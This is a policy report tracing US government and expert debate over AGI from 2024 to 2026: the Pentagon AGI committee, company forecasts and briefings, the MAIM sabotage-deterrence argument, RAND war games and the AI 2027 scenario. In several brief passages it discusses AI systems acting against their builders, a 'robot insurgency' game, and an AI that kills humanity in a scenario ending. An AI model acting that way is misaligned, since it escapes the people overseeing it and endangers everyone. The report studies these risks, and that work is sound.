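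The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee, and the second-ranking officers of the armed services sit on it. The text of the law, in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), gives them six jobs:

- Write a policy for testing, adopting and governing AI more advanced than any that exists, including systems that approach or achieve AGI.
- Forecast which technologies could lead to AGI, from frontier models and AI agents to chips that imitate the brain.
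- Assess where adversaries are heading, including any attempt to build AGI.
- Study how putting advanced AI into military networks would affect commanders.
- Draw up a strategy for adopting it, with ways for people to override the AI.
- Prepare defenses against an adversary that uses advanced AI or AGI.

In the section, Congress used the broad definition of "artificial intelligence" from its 2018 defense act, but it did not define AGI. The committee's members can therefore legally choose either a demanding or an easy standard for what counts as AGI.

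The Pentagon had to set up the committee by 1 April 2026, and its members must meet at least once every three months. It is not publicly known whether they have met. A Congressional Research Service brief (2026) dated six days after the deadline described only what the law requires. The deputy secretary must send Congress a report by 31 January 2027 and must publish the unclassified part. The committee's authority ends on 31 December 2027.

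A senator could vote for a study of AGI out of fear of losing to China or fear of losing control of AI, so the committee's creation does not show that Congress wanted a race. ARI, an advocacy group that favours AI safeguards and lobbied on the act, counts the committee among its successes.

### The documents compared

| Document | What AI is | Main threat | What the state should build | Role of companies |
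|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSCAI, 2021 | Many applied tools, with AGI a long-term research goal | Adopting AI more slowly than China; reliance on Taiwanese chips | Research budgets, chip plants, a digital academy, an AI-ready military | Research partners and suppliers |
| China commission, 2024 | A single capability, AGI, that one country acquires first | China getting it first | A crash programme with no stated cost, date or agency | Contractors with first call on supplies |
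| SCSP, 2024–2025 | A technology that could reach AGI as soon as 2025–2027 | Losing the technological lead to China | A White House council and regular comparisons with rivals | Innovators who leave gaps for government to fill |
| Gladstone AI, 2025 | Superintelligence that a national project might build | Chinese spying and sabotage, and loss of control | Secure data centres with trusted parts | Builders with weak security |
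| Section 1535, 2025 | Existing AI and future systems that may reach AGI | Adversaries' use of advanced AI; commanders losing oversight | A committee, a policy and a strategy | None specified |

The goal changed most. NSCAI's members had rejected the comparison with the space race, but Kuiken offered it as a model. In his version, the AI race has a finish line, so coming second could mean losing everything, and it makes sense to spend whatever is needed.

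Attitudes to China had also hardened, and beliefs about AGI explain only part of that. In 2021 NSCAI's members thought America could compete without "severing all technology commerce", as Jodi Xu Klein reported in *US must face artificial intelligence competition from China*. The 2024 commissioners wanted to repeal China's normal trade status and restrict Chinese investment in biotechnology, both of which they could have recommended without believing anything about AGI.

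NSCAI's older proposals on talent, procurement and adoption had more influence on legislation than the call for an AGI Manhattan Project. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, of the Institute for Law & AI, counted nearly two dozen AI provisions in the 2026 defense act, many of them meant to speed up adoption. Three of the act's provisions could have been written in 2021. Section 224 lets the Pentagon set up AI institutes for research and training, according to AGORA's entry for that section (2025). According to the Congressional Research Service, Section 1533 creates a team to set common standards for buying and testing AI models, and Section 1534 creates a task force to build isolated computing environments where the armed forces can try out AI.

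Many officials never adopted the new language about AGI. Randall Schriver, the China commission's vice chair in early 2025, joined Kuiken for the Axios interview about the AGI project, but spoke about regulation, complacency and export controls. In December 2024 a House task force led by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, published a 273-page report on what Congress should do about AI. *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI* (Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2025) describes a programme of regulatory standards and support for innovation. The task force did not endorse the Manhattan Project idea, which the commissioners had published four weeks earlier.

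## 2025: company forecasts, private briefings and moves between laboratories and government

While members of Congress considered the commission's idea, the companies building the most capable models made their case to the executive branch, partly in writing and partly in private meetings. Most of what the public knows about those meetings comes from the companies.

### OpenAI's estimate of its lead

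Before OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, Katrina Mulligan's team at the company spoke to senior officials, including some at the National Security Council and the Energy Department. OpenAI told them it believed it was four to six months ahead of its competitors. Five months later, DeepSeek released R1. Mulligan described the talks at a Washington conference in June 2025 (The Washington Times, 2025).

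OpenAI's estimate of its lead was about right. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, a little over four months after o1. The following week David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, said in Fox News' *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race* that R1 was "basically comparable" to o1 and that America was three to six months ahead. In May, *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025), by the intelligence company Recorded Future, gave the same range. The China commission had reported a much larger lead in November.

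But Mulligan said OpenAI had expected another American laboratory to be the first to reproduce its reasoning method, and that DeepSeek's success was a "jarring moment" for the company, its competitors and the government. An official who heard "four to six months" in 2024 could easily have assumed that Google would close the gap and that China was much further behind.

The episode probably both helped and hurt the companies' credibility. DeepSeek had no reason to flatter OpenAI, and it published both its model and an account of its methods, which gave officials independent evidence that OpenAI's breakthrough was real. But officials also had reason to doubt what an American company could tell them about China, the subject that mattered most to the National Security Council, because it had no special knowledge of a laboratory in Hangzhou. How far officials' trust changed is not publicly known,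 and Mulligan, who witnessed the original briefing, is not a neutral source on it.

Afterwards, AI companies and policy researchers cited DeepSeek to support policies they already favoured. OpenAI wanted relief from state laws, and Anthropic wanted tighter chip controls and more government testing. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress told the House science committee that DeepSeek relied on Nvidia's chips and that this gave Washington leverage.

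### Altman's session with officials

Ten days after R1 came out, Sam Altman met officials and other influential people in Washington. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) had reported on 19 January that he had scheduled a closed-door briefing for the 30th. It also reported industry talk that a leading company, possibly OpenAI, would soon announce "Ph.D.-level super-agents", programs that could do complex work without step-by-step instructions. Several OpenAI employees had told friends that recent progress left them "jazzed and spooked".

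OpenAI had announced the meeting when it published its economic proposals, according to The Decoder, so it was less secret than it sounded. Axios' *Altman gives AI show-and-tell to D.C. power players* (2025) included a photograph from OpenAI of Altman with Kevin Weil, the company's chief product officer. Three days later OpenAI released deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes long reports. It saved analysts time but could not do a scientist's job.

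Some people at OpenAI tried to lower expectations. Noam Brown, a researcher there, complained on social media of "vague AI hype" and said plenty of research problems remained unsolved. The day after the first Axios report, Altman wrote that OpenAI had not built AGI.

OpenAI was also selling to the people it was briefing. On the day of Altman's session, NPR (2025) interviewed Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, about a new agreement to supply models to the national laboratories for work on cybersecurity, energy and nuclear security.

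### What the companies wrote in March

In February 2025 the White House science office asked for comments on the AI Action Plan that Trump had ordered. Just Security lists companies, think tanks, business groups and news publishers among those that replied before the March deadline. Of the three largest model developers to do so, only Anthropic gave a date, and its wording varied:

- In the filing of 6 March, Anthropic (2025) wrote that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027".
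- The same filing began with a firmer claim about a longer period: "Powerful AI technology will be built during this Administration." Trump's term ends in January 2029.
- In a summary for the public, Anthropic wrote, "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027", and attributed this to an essay by Dario Amodei. In that essay, published in October 2024, Amodei had written that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might also take much longer.

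The filing describes an early possibility, while the summary makes a prediction. If nothing fits the definition by mid-2027, the summary will be wrong but the filing may still be right. An official who remembers only that "Anthropic says 2026 or 2027" misses this distinction.

The filing gives a demanding version of Anthropic's definition. The system must be able to match a Nobel Prize winner in most disciplines, use a computer as a person does, work alone for weeks, and control laboratory equipment and robots through digital connections. Amodei called this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

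Lehane (2025), who signed OpenAI's filing of 13 March, wrote that America's AI sector "approaches artificial general intelligence" but gave no date for reaching it. In the same sentence, he said the Chinese Communist Party meant to overtake the United States by 2030. Beijing set its 2030 target in 2017 for leadership in AI generally.

Lehane did make an argument about speed. He wrote that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. On that formula, every tenfold increase in spending adds the same amount of intelligence, so each step costs ten times as much as the one before. Such spending pays only if the value of intelligence rises even faster. Suppose that one more step multiplies the economic value by $m$. With resources $R$, value then grows as

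$$m^{\log_{10} R} = R^{\log_{10} m},$$

which outpaces spending only if $m$ is greater than 10. Lehane wrote that OpenAI believes value grows faster than exponentially, so that $m$ itself keeps rising. He gave figures for falling prices and for how quickly computers now beat people at new tests, but none for this belief. OpenAI was then helping to lead Stargate, a $500 billion plan to build data centres, which needed investors to share it.

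Google's twelve-page *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) mentions AGI once, in a passage on technical standards that cites "progress toward Artificial General Intelligence" as a reason for the government to work with industry on security risks. Google gave no date, and its blog summary of the filing leaves AGI out. That same month, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told reporters that he expected human-level AI in five to ten years. The filing is therefore better evidence of what Google's policy staff thought would persuade the White House than of what the company expected.

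### What they asked for

All three companies wanted faster government purchasing, more electricity and some federal capacity to test models. They disagreed most about chip exports. Under the diffusion rule, buyers in most countries could order up to about 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $40 million, without a licence. Anthropic wanted to lower that limit. It also wanted controls on the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for sale to China. The H20 was weak at initial training, but it was good at generating text, which companies do in huge quantities when they train reasoning models. OpenAI wanted to keep the rule's three tiers of countries, but move many more countries into the top tier and remove the caps there. Google, which rents out computing power worldwide, thought the rule might be counterproductive.

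OpenAI and Google both asked Washington to override state laws on frontier models and to protect the use of copyrighted material in training. Lehane counted 781 proposed state bills and wrote that without access to copyrighted material "the race for AI is effectively over". Fortune (2025) noted that OpenAI mentioned China often in these requests. Lehane could have made the same requests if AGI were 30 years away, because neither state laws nor copyright has much to do with when it arrives.

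Anthropic relied more on its forecast. It asked the government to make foreign AI development a top intelligence priority, speed up security clearances for company staff and set up classified channels between the laboratories and the intelligence agencies. It also proposed that agencies identify every task in which federal employees process text, images, audio or video, and add AI to it. An official could read this last proposal as preparation for powerful AI or as a very large sales opportunity.

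When the White House published its AI plan in July, Anthropic said that many of the plan's recommendations reflected the company's own. Officials could take Anthropic's advice on power, testing and adoption without endorsing its forecast of when AGI would arrive.

### Who moved

Several of the people carrying these messages had recently worked on the other side.

| Person | From | To | When |
|---|---|---|---|
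| Katrina Mulligan | US Army; earlier the Justice Department, the intelligence director's office and Obama's NSC | OpenAI, national security partnerships | Early 2024 |
| Paul Christiano | Former OpenAI researcher | Head of AI safety, AI Safety Institute | April 2024 |
| Paul Nakasone | Director of the National Security Agency until early 2024 | OpenAI's board | June 2024 |
| David Sacks | Venture capital investor | White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency | January 2025 |
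| Michael Kratsios | Scale AI, a data company | Director of the White House science office | March 2025 |
| Kevin Weil | OpenAI's chief product officer | Army Reserve officer, part time, while still at OpenAI | June 2025 |
| Tarun Chhabra | Biden's NSC until January 2025 | Head of national security, Anthropic | By July 2025 |

The Washington Times (2025) gives the dates for Nakasone and Mulligan. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with security clearances, reported that Mulligan joined when ChatGPT was "barely six months old", which would mean mid-2023. But she told an audience in July 2025 that she had started about a year and a half earlier, which matches the newspaper's date.

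Mulligan was speaking beside Chhabra at a conference in Colorado. Their discussion, in Aspen Security Forum's *Cracking the Code* (2025), is the best public account of how people like them influence officials. Mulligan said the government had no routine way to see new models before release and depended on "people like myself and Tarun" inside the companies deciding that they had to talk to the national security community. Both could tell which results would matter to an intelligence agency, and their former colleagues had reason to take their calls.

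They also brought evidence in a form officials could use. Mulligan's team built demonstrations around drone development and satellite image analysis, because a model's score on a mathematics test means little to a general. Fist told the House committee that the people building and testing the best models were often in their twenties and almost entirely outside government. An agency without such people has to rely on others to interpret their work.

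The demonstrations came with a vocabulary, and officials who pick up its phrases may also pick up the assumptions behind them. Mulligan told ClearanceJobs that GPT-3.5 had felt like a junior-high student and that GPT-4 was suddenly passing the bar exam. Leopold Aschenbrenner had used the same school-age comparison, which Trent Kannegieter had criticised. At Aspen, Chhabra said there were three races with China, to build the most advanced models, to spread American AI abroad and to adopt it at home. Mulligan referred to winning "the race to AGI" as if everyone present agreed that such a race existed.

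Asked whether officials took the technology seriously, Mulligan answered, "When they understand it, they take it seriously." That may often be true, but it suggests that anyone who remains unconvinced doesn't understand the technology. An official who had studied the forecasts carefully and still expected AGI in 2045 would not fit her description.

Such influence depends on individuals, so an election can undo much of it. Mulligan said that OpenAI had spent a long time educating Biden's officials, then lost six months or more to the change of administration and had to start again with "a whole new cast of characters". The people who move into government also don't all share the same belief about AGI. Sacks came from technology investment, and by August 2025 he was publicly dismissing predictions of a rapid leap to AGI.

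### Interest and inside knowledge

AI companies have an incentive to say AGI is near, because the forecast helps them raise money, makes their products seem essential to defense and strengthens the case for denying chips to their Chinese competitors. Axios noted that investors also have reason to present small advances as epic ones. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Mulligan praised the Pentagon for not writing detailed requirements first, because "the government doesn't know what it needs AI to do for it". She may well have been right, but this meant the suppliers were advising their customer on what to buy.

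But financial interest does not explain the March filings very well. All three companies wanted favours from the same White House, yet only Anthropic gave a date. Google earns most of its money from advertising and has less need to excite investors, which could account for its silence but not for OpenAI's. Anthropic also made statements that might have lost it business. It reported that its newest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had become better at supporting parts of biological weapons development, and said that developers like itself should have to test for such risks if the evidence showed they were critical. A sceptic could reply that alarming results advertise a powerful product, and that large companies can afford testing rules better than small ones.

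The best argument for listening to the companies is that they see results before anyone else. In 2024, OpenAI privately briefed officials on a real advance that the public had not yet seen. But this advantage lasts only for roughly the months between a result inside the laboratory and its release. It gave OpenAI good grounds for describing its next model, but it did much less to support Anthropic's forecast about 2027, which depended on extending trends that outsiders could also follow.

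Officials therefore had reason to believe the companies' claims about existing models, to discount their forecasts, and to ask for tests in both cases. Anthropic and OpenAI each proposed ways for the government to run such tests, but OpenAI wanted the tests to be voluntary and to come with protection from state laws and liability.

### The forecasts and the evidence in late 2026

The period Anthropic named has begun. Anthropic reports that in 2026 its Claude Mythos Preview model found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in operating systems, browsers and other software. OpenAI announced in May 2026 that one of its models had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry. No model could do either in March 2025, and officials who had dismissed the companies' talk of rapid progress as salesmanship were wrong about where the technology was heading.

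These results meet only part of Anthropic's definition. A new result in geometry is evidence of exceptional ability in one branch of mathematics, and finding software flaws is work that a computer can largely check. Neither establishes Nobel-level ability in biology or engineering, or the ability to run a laboratory for weeks.

One of Anthropic's supporting forecasts already looks too high. Anthropic projected that by 2027, training a single frontier model would require networked clusters drawing about 5 gigawatts. To reach that, a company would have to link three sites as big as the largest one Epoch AI expects to exist at the start of 2028.

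The companies still present their evidence and their requests together. In a 2026 letter urging the US government to secure computing capacity for its own use, OpenAI cited the geometry result. Mathematicians can check the proof regardless of what OpenAI hopes to gain from it, but the proof doesn't settle whether the government should buy more computing power, and OpenAI would profit if it did.

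## Late 2024 to 2026: books, essays and exercises by former officials

While the companies argued about when AGI would arrive, former officials and their co-authors wrote books, think-tank papers and essays, and ran war games, about what a government should do without a reliable date. Most of them treated AGI or superintelligence as a serious possibility without predicting when it would come.

### Kissinger's last book

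*Genesis* came out on 19 November 2024, the same day the China commission called for an AGI Manhattan Project. Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, had worked on it with Eric Schmidt and Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft research chief. According to the Kirkus review, Kissinger had "closely mentored" the other two on the diplomatic side of the subject before he died in 2023.

In *Genesis*, Kissinger, Mundie and Schmidt argue that the first country to have a superintelligence might immediately try to stop anyone else from getting one, and that its rivals, expecting this, would consider acting first. Their argument does not depend on a date. Publishers Weekly's review of *Genesis* picks out a more familiar danger from the book, that countries will use AI to attack each other's digital infrastructure with much stronger computer viruses. They want governments to align AI with human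 values and to agree among themselves on what those values are, but an official could not turn these principles into a budget request.

Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2024) calls the book frustrating to read but says it "lends a bit of authority to concerns about AI". Lending that authority was probably the book's main effect in Washington. In December Mundie discussed it with John Hamre, a former deputy secretary of defense who heads CSIS. CSIS's announcement, *Book Launch* (2024), described Mundie as an adviser to OpenAI, so he had some connection to the companies' campaign.

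### Five problems for the Pentagon

Jim Mitre, a former Pentagon official, and his RAND colleague Joel Predd offered something closer to a planner's checklist in February 2025. As Berkman Klein Center's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* summarises their position, AGI is plausible enough for security officials to take seriously, but its pace and its consequences are very uncertain. They named five problems:

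- A country might use AGI to invent a "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack that disables an enemy's defenses.
- AGI might shift power more slowly, by changing which countries have the strongest economies and armies.
- People without expertise might be able to make weapons of mass destruction.
- AI systems might act on their own, against the wishes of the people who built them.
- The pursuit of AGI might make the world less stable, whether or not anyone achieves it.

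Only the last of these can happen without very capable AI. Governments that believe a rival is about to gain a decisive advantage may rush or miscalculate, even if they are wrong about the technology.

Mitre (2025) presented *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* to a Senate Armed Services subcommittee on 25 March. He asked what the government would do if a company announced, "in the next few years", a model equivalent to a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent of human ones. He was not forecasting this, but the question gave senators a concrete event to plan for. Four months later, Mike Rounds, who chaired the subcommittee, introduced his bill for a Pentagon AGI committee. The timing suggests Mitre may have influenced him, but Rounds had been working on AI for years.

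In a talk that June, which NSI summarised in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), Mitre stressed that progress on one problem could make another worse. If the government moved all the best models to a few secret sites, for example, terrorists would find it harder to steal them, but China would also find it harder to tell what America was building and might assume the worst.

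### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) made the most detailed proposal that March in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Schmidt had chaired the 2021 commission and later warned against fixating on AGI. Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI, a data company that sells to the Pentagon, and left in June to lead Meta's superintelligence laboratory. The three wrote that AI researchers now anticipate superintelligence, but their argument does not depend on its arriving in a particular year. They considered the term AGI too vague to be useful.

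The paper has three parts: deterring rivals, keeping dangerous AI from terrorists, and staying competitive. The deterrence proposal attracted most of the attention. With the United States in the lead, it works like this:

1. American developers prepare to let AI systems do all the research needed to build better AI, without people. Hendrycks and colleagues call this an *intelligence recursion*.
2. China's leaders fear that it will succeed and give America superweapons, perhaps including a way to disable Chinese nuclear forces. They also fear that the Americans will lose control of the AI, which would endanger China too.
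3. Since either outcome could destroy them, they threaten to sabotage the project. They might begin by spying and secretly corrupting the training of models, then move to open cyberattacks, then to strikes on data centres and finally to threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI.
4. American leaders expect this and do not start the recursion. Chinese leaders hold back for the same reason.
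5. Because each side can wreck the other's project, both have a reason to accept inspections and settle what is allowed.

Hendrycks and colleagues call this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, states threaten to sabotage an AI project before it is finished, rather than to retaliate after an attack as in nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues deny advocating attacks and say that states would have these incentives anyway.

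The scheme requires both countries to leave their data centres somewhat vulnerable, so it conflicts with Leopold Aschenbrenner's plan to move AI research into heavily guarded sites. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if the projects became very hard to hack or sabotage, deterrence would rest on the threat of missile strikes alone, which would be dangerously unstable.

### Would either side see it coming?

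In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence point by point. A missile launch is unmistakable, but an AI project may be hidden, and even a rival that can see it may not know how dangerous the AI is. MIRI, a research institute that wants an international halt to superintelligence development, adds in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that a model trained to be better at programming will also be better at AI research. Developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and they often find ways to improve it after training.

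Hendrycks and his colleague Khoja answered the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They point out that frontier data centres cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that their owners can't easily put them underground. They also say that most AI companies have poor security and that intelligence agencies will routinely spy on such projects.

This is a good answer on whether China could find the data centres. But the same chips can serve chatbot customers or run automated researchers, and satellite photographs can't show which they are doing. Inspectors could check, and Hendrycks and colleagues say the threat of sabotage would persuade states to let them in. MIRI calls this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish something it needs the inspectors to detect.

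### Where to draw the line

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that threatening to respond when a rival reaches "AGI" would be useless, because nobody could say when that had happened. They propose using the start of an intelligence recursion as the red line instead.

MIRI objects that companies will automate research gradually. If AI does a little more of the work each month, China has no clear reason to attack in any particular month. Deterrence scholars call this "salami slicing". By the time AI is obviously improving itself, it may be too late to stop the process. One critic, David Abecassis, thinks the process could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, while Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections give months or years. Neither estimate can be checked against a historical case.

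Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a red line can be vague. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without defining "sufficiently", and no rival has taken down the power grid. But everyone would notice a national blackout, while the two governments would need a good view inside each other's laboratories to know that research had become fully automated.

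### Would sabotage deter, or start a war?

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue that the threat of sabotage gives a state little incentive to give up its superintelligence project. The state loses the project if it obeys, and also if it defies the threat and is sabotaged, so it may as well try.

A little algebra shows how much depends on this. Let $G$ be what a state would gain from sole control of superintelligence, $L$ the extra harm it would suffer from sabotage compared with stopping voluntarily, and $p$ the chance that sabotage works. The state does better on average by holding back only if

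$$pL > (1-p)G, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{G}{G+L}.$$

If the prize is worth nine times the extra harm, sabotage has to work more than 90 percent of the time. If Rehman and colleagues are right and $L$ is close to zero, it has to work almost every time. Cautious leaders might hold back even if sabotage were less likely to work, as MIRI acknowledges, but leaders who expect their rival to race if they stop would take more risk.

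MIRI expects the sabotage that MAIM relies on to delay a rival but not stop it. It notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. Developers can also restore a damaged model from a saved copy, and rebuild or move a damaged data centre.

A state can raise $L$ by threatening more than the AI project, but that makes war more likely. Wildeford and Delaney note that under Trump's 2018 nuclear policy, the United States might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might decide that American domination is a smaller risk than nuclear war, and if American officials expected that, they would not believe China's threat.

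Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the danger of war comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They think a known sequence of escalating steps gives both sides chances to back down. They also say MAIM can be useful even if it does not stop a determined rival, because the rival will have to spend money and time protecting its project, which will reveal its intentions.

The point about the race is fair, since Chinese leaders could consider bombing an American data centre whether or not anyone had written a paper about it. But on deterrence, Hendrycks and Khoja defend a weaker claim than the original, which was that states are too afraid of sabotage to try for sole control. They now accept that some may try anyway, more slowly and more visibly. They also compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, but China, unlike Iran, has hundreds of nuclear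 weapons with which it could retaliate.

The critics proposed several alternatives. MIRI would draw the red line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Inspectors could monitor both, but the world would have to give up some of the benefits of advanced AI. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, favours mutual restraint and resilience over threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, draw on measures that steadied the Cold War nuclear rivalry and propose making America's AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack. A planner cannot follow both this advice and that of Hendrycks and colleagues, who want AI projects to remain vulnerable to sabotage.

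### Practising for the day after

Some of the evidence in this debate comes from war games. MIRI reports, from what it admits is a small sample, that players acting as America and China in AI games commonly sabotage each other's projects, which slows both projects without stopping them. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, drew on 43 games of *Intelligence Rising* played over four years and concluded that races were destabilising, that international cooperation was crucial to avoiding disaster, and that companies' interests were hard to reconcile with national ones.

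RAND designed its "Day After AGI" exercises around decisions that officials would have to make. It had used the "Day After" method since the 1990s for nuclear and cyber crises. Players deal with an imaginary future emergency, then return to the present and discuss what the government should do now to prepare. In the AGI version, the players act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that meets without the president, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes each scenario as both an acute crisis and a sign that AI is about to transform the world.

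Girven, one of the RAND researchers, wrote in October 2025 that the team had run 52 two-hour sessions in about a year, using nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours. That is roughly 13 players a session. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now says it has run hundreds of simulations.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions in which players had to recommend a response to a worldwide cyber emergency. The responses they favored depended heavily on whom they blamed, since threatening Beijing makes sense if China is responsible but is useless or worse if AI systems are acting on their own. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten sessions of another scenario, in which someone accidentally releases a virus created with AI and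 causes a pandemic. The 119 participants included senior government officials.

Such exercises can show that the government has no plan, that two departments both think they are in charge, or that nobody knows how to contact the right person in Beijing. They cannot show that AGI is near, because their designers assume its arrival. The chance of an AGI crisis depends on how likely AGI is to arrive and how likely its arrival is to cause a crisis, and an exercise provides some information about only the second.

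The exercises could still spread the belief that AGI is near. Psychologists have found that people tend to think an event is more likely after imagining it in detail. An official who has spent two hours deciding whether to shut down the internet may then expect AGI sooner, despite having learned nothing about when it will arrive.

### Preparing without a date

In *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, Mitre and Predd call the threshold to AGI "unknown, potentially unknowable" and expect increasingly advanced AI to transform economies and armies whether or not a company reaches AGI soon. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (2026), Predd, Baker and colleagues aim to turn a polarised argument into concrete strategies.

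Former Biden officials made their own recommendations in *Foreign Affairs*. Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's former policy chief, argued in January 2025 that America led in AI and that Trump should build on Biden's work to keep that lead. In July he and Mitre wrote that innovation alone would not be enough to compete with China. That autumn, in "The AI Grand Bargain", Ben Buchanan and his former White House colleague Teddy Collins proposed that the government help AI companies get energy and foreign talent, and the companies do more for national security in return.

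Jake Sullivan addressed the uncertainty most directly. In January 2026, he and Tal Feldman, a law student who had built AI systems in government, published *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. They thought Washington had enough predictions and needed a way to choose among policies without relying on a prediction. They asked three questions: whether AI will reach superintelligence or level off for a long time, whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is really racing to build the best models. Each question has two answers, which makes eight possible worlds.

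| World | Superintelligence? | Catching up | Is China racing? | What Washington should mainly do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Hard | Yes | Consider a new Manhattan Project, tighten export controls, seek restraint with China |
| 2 | Yes | Hard | No | Protect the lead and slow down where safety requires it |
| 3 | Yes | Easy | Yes | Keep racing, and strengthen cyber and biological defenses |
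| 4 | Yes | Easy | No | Use a brief lead to build safeguards or block others |
| 5 | No | Hard | Yes | Fund research steadily and adopt AI quickly |
| 6 | No | Hard | No | Concentrate on safety and broad prosperity |
| 7 | No | Easy | Yes | Spread American systems abroad, perhaps by releasing models openly |
| 8 | No | Easy | No | Make American systems the default abroad |

Sullivan and Feldman suggest a Manhattan Project only for the first of these worlds, whereas the China commission had recommended one without saying what it assumed about the other two questions. Export controls make sense in more of the worlds. They are most useful in World 1, but they would also slow China in World 5, where superintelligence never arrives. They are least useful in World 7, where China can copy American advances. This supports Buchanan's claim that the chip controls did not depend on AGI, although their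 usefulness does depend on China finding it hard to catch up.

Sullivan and Feldman want the National Security Council to choose the world it considers most likely, test each policy against that world, and check that the policy would not be disastrous in the others. Intelligence agencies would watch for signs that the odds were changing. The government would keep a plan ready for each of the eight worlds.

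This method does not free officials from forecasting, because they still have to pick a most likely world. How much the forecast matters depends on the price of the policy. Preparing is worthwhile on average when

$$p > \frac{C}{B},$$

where $p$ is the chance of AGI in the period, $C$ the cost of preparing and $B$ the benefit if AGI arrives. A $1 billion testing programme that would prevent $100 billion of damage is worth having if the chance of AGI is above 1 percent. Almost anyone could support it, including an official who expects AGI in 2060. A $300 billion crash programme with a benefit of $1 trillion needs a chance above 30 percent, and more if the programme itself could provoke sabotage or war. An official who backs the crash programme as a mere precaution has therefore made a fairly confident forecast, whether or not she says so.

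## 2025: the second Trump administration's first year

While Biden's former officials were publishing advice about AGI, the people who could act on it worked for Donald Trump. As far as the public record shows, none of the seven officials discussed here forecast AGI within a few years. David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan said people who expected it soon were wrong. Michael Kratsios, Pete Hegseth and Emil Michael talked about building, selling and using AI, as if the date of AGI did not matter. Vice President JD Vance and Dean Ball took some dangers of advanced AI seriously without giving a date for AGI.

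### Vance in Paris

On 11 February 2025, Vance told governments and companies at the AI Action Summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, according to *Read*, The Spectator's transcript of the speech. He also said that AI "will never replace human beings" and would make people more productive, in a passage reproduced in Boston Global Forum's *Four Pillars Roundup*.

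Taken literally, "never" rules out the main economic effect that people expect from AGI. But Vance was also making a promise to workers. In *Emergency blog post*, written at a Paris airport that week, Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, noted that Vance had sided with economic populists on jobs over the technology investors in Trump's coalition. Brundage also heard some concern about extreme risks from Vance, who had said that safety could not be abandoned entirely and that America must protect both its AI and its chips from theft. He concluded that Vance might accept light rules aimed at the worst dangers, though he admitted he was reading between the lines.

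### "AI 2027"

On 3 April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published *AI 2027*, a scenario of how superintelligence might arrive. Kokotajlo was the former OpenAI employee who had risked his equity to speak freely. In the scenario, an invented American company called OpenBrain automates programming early in 2027, then AI research, and has superintelligence by the end of the year. China steals one of its models before then. The scenario has two endings. In the "race" ending, American leaders continue because they fear China, and the AI kills humanity. In the "slowdown" ending, the company pauses to build AI that people can monitor, and a small group of Americans keeps control.

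The authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AGI, but their median estimates were somewhat later. When a forecast has a long tail of later dates, someone can consider 2027 more likely than any other year and still expect AGI to arrive after it.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) reviewed their own predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. In July 2026 they raised the figure to about 75 percent. The scenario allowed 2.75 years from publication to superintelligence. At 65 percent of the pace, this would take $2.75/0.65 \approx 4.2$ years, until mid-2029, and at 75 percent it would take about 3.7 years, until December 2028. They expect slower growth in computing power and staff to delay the date, and AI's own contribution to research to bring it forward.

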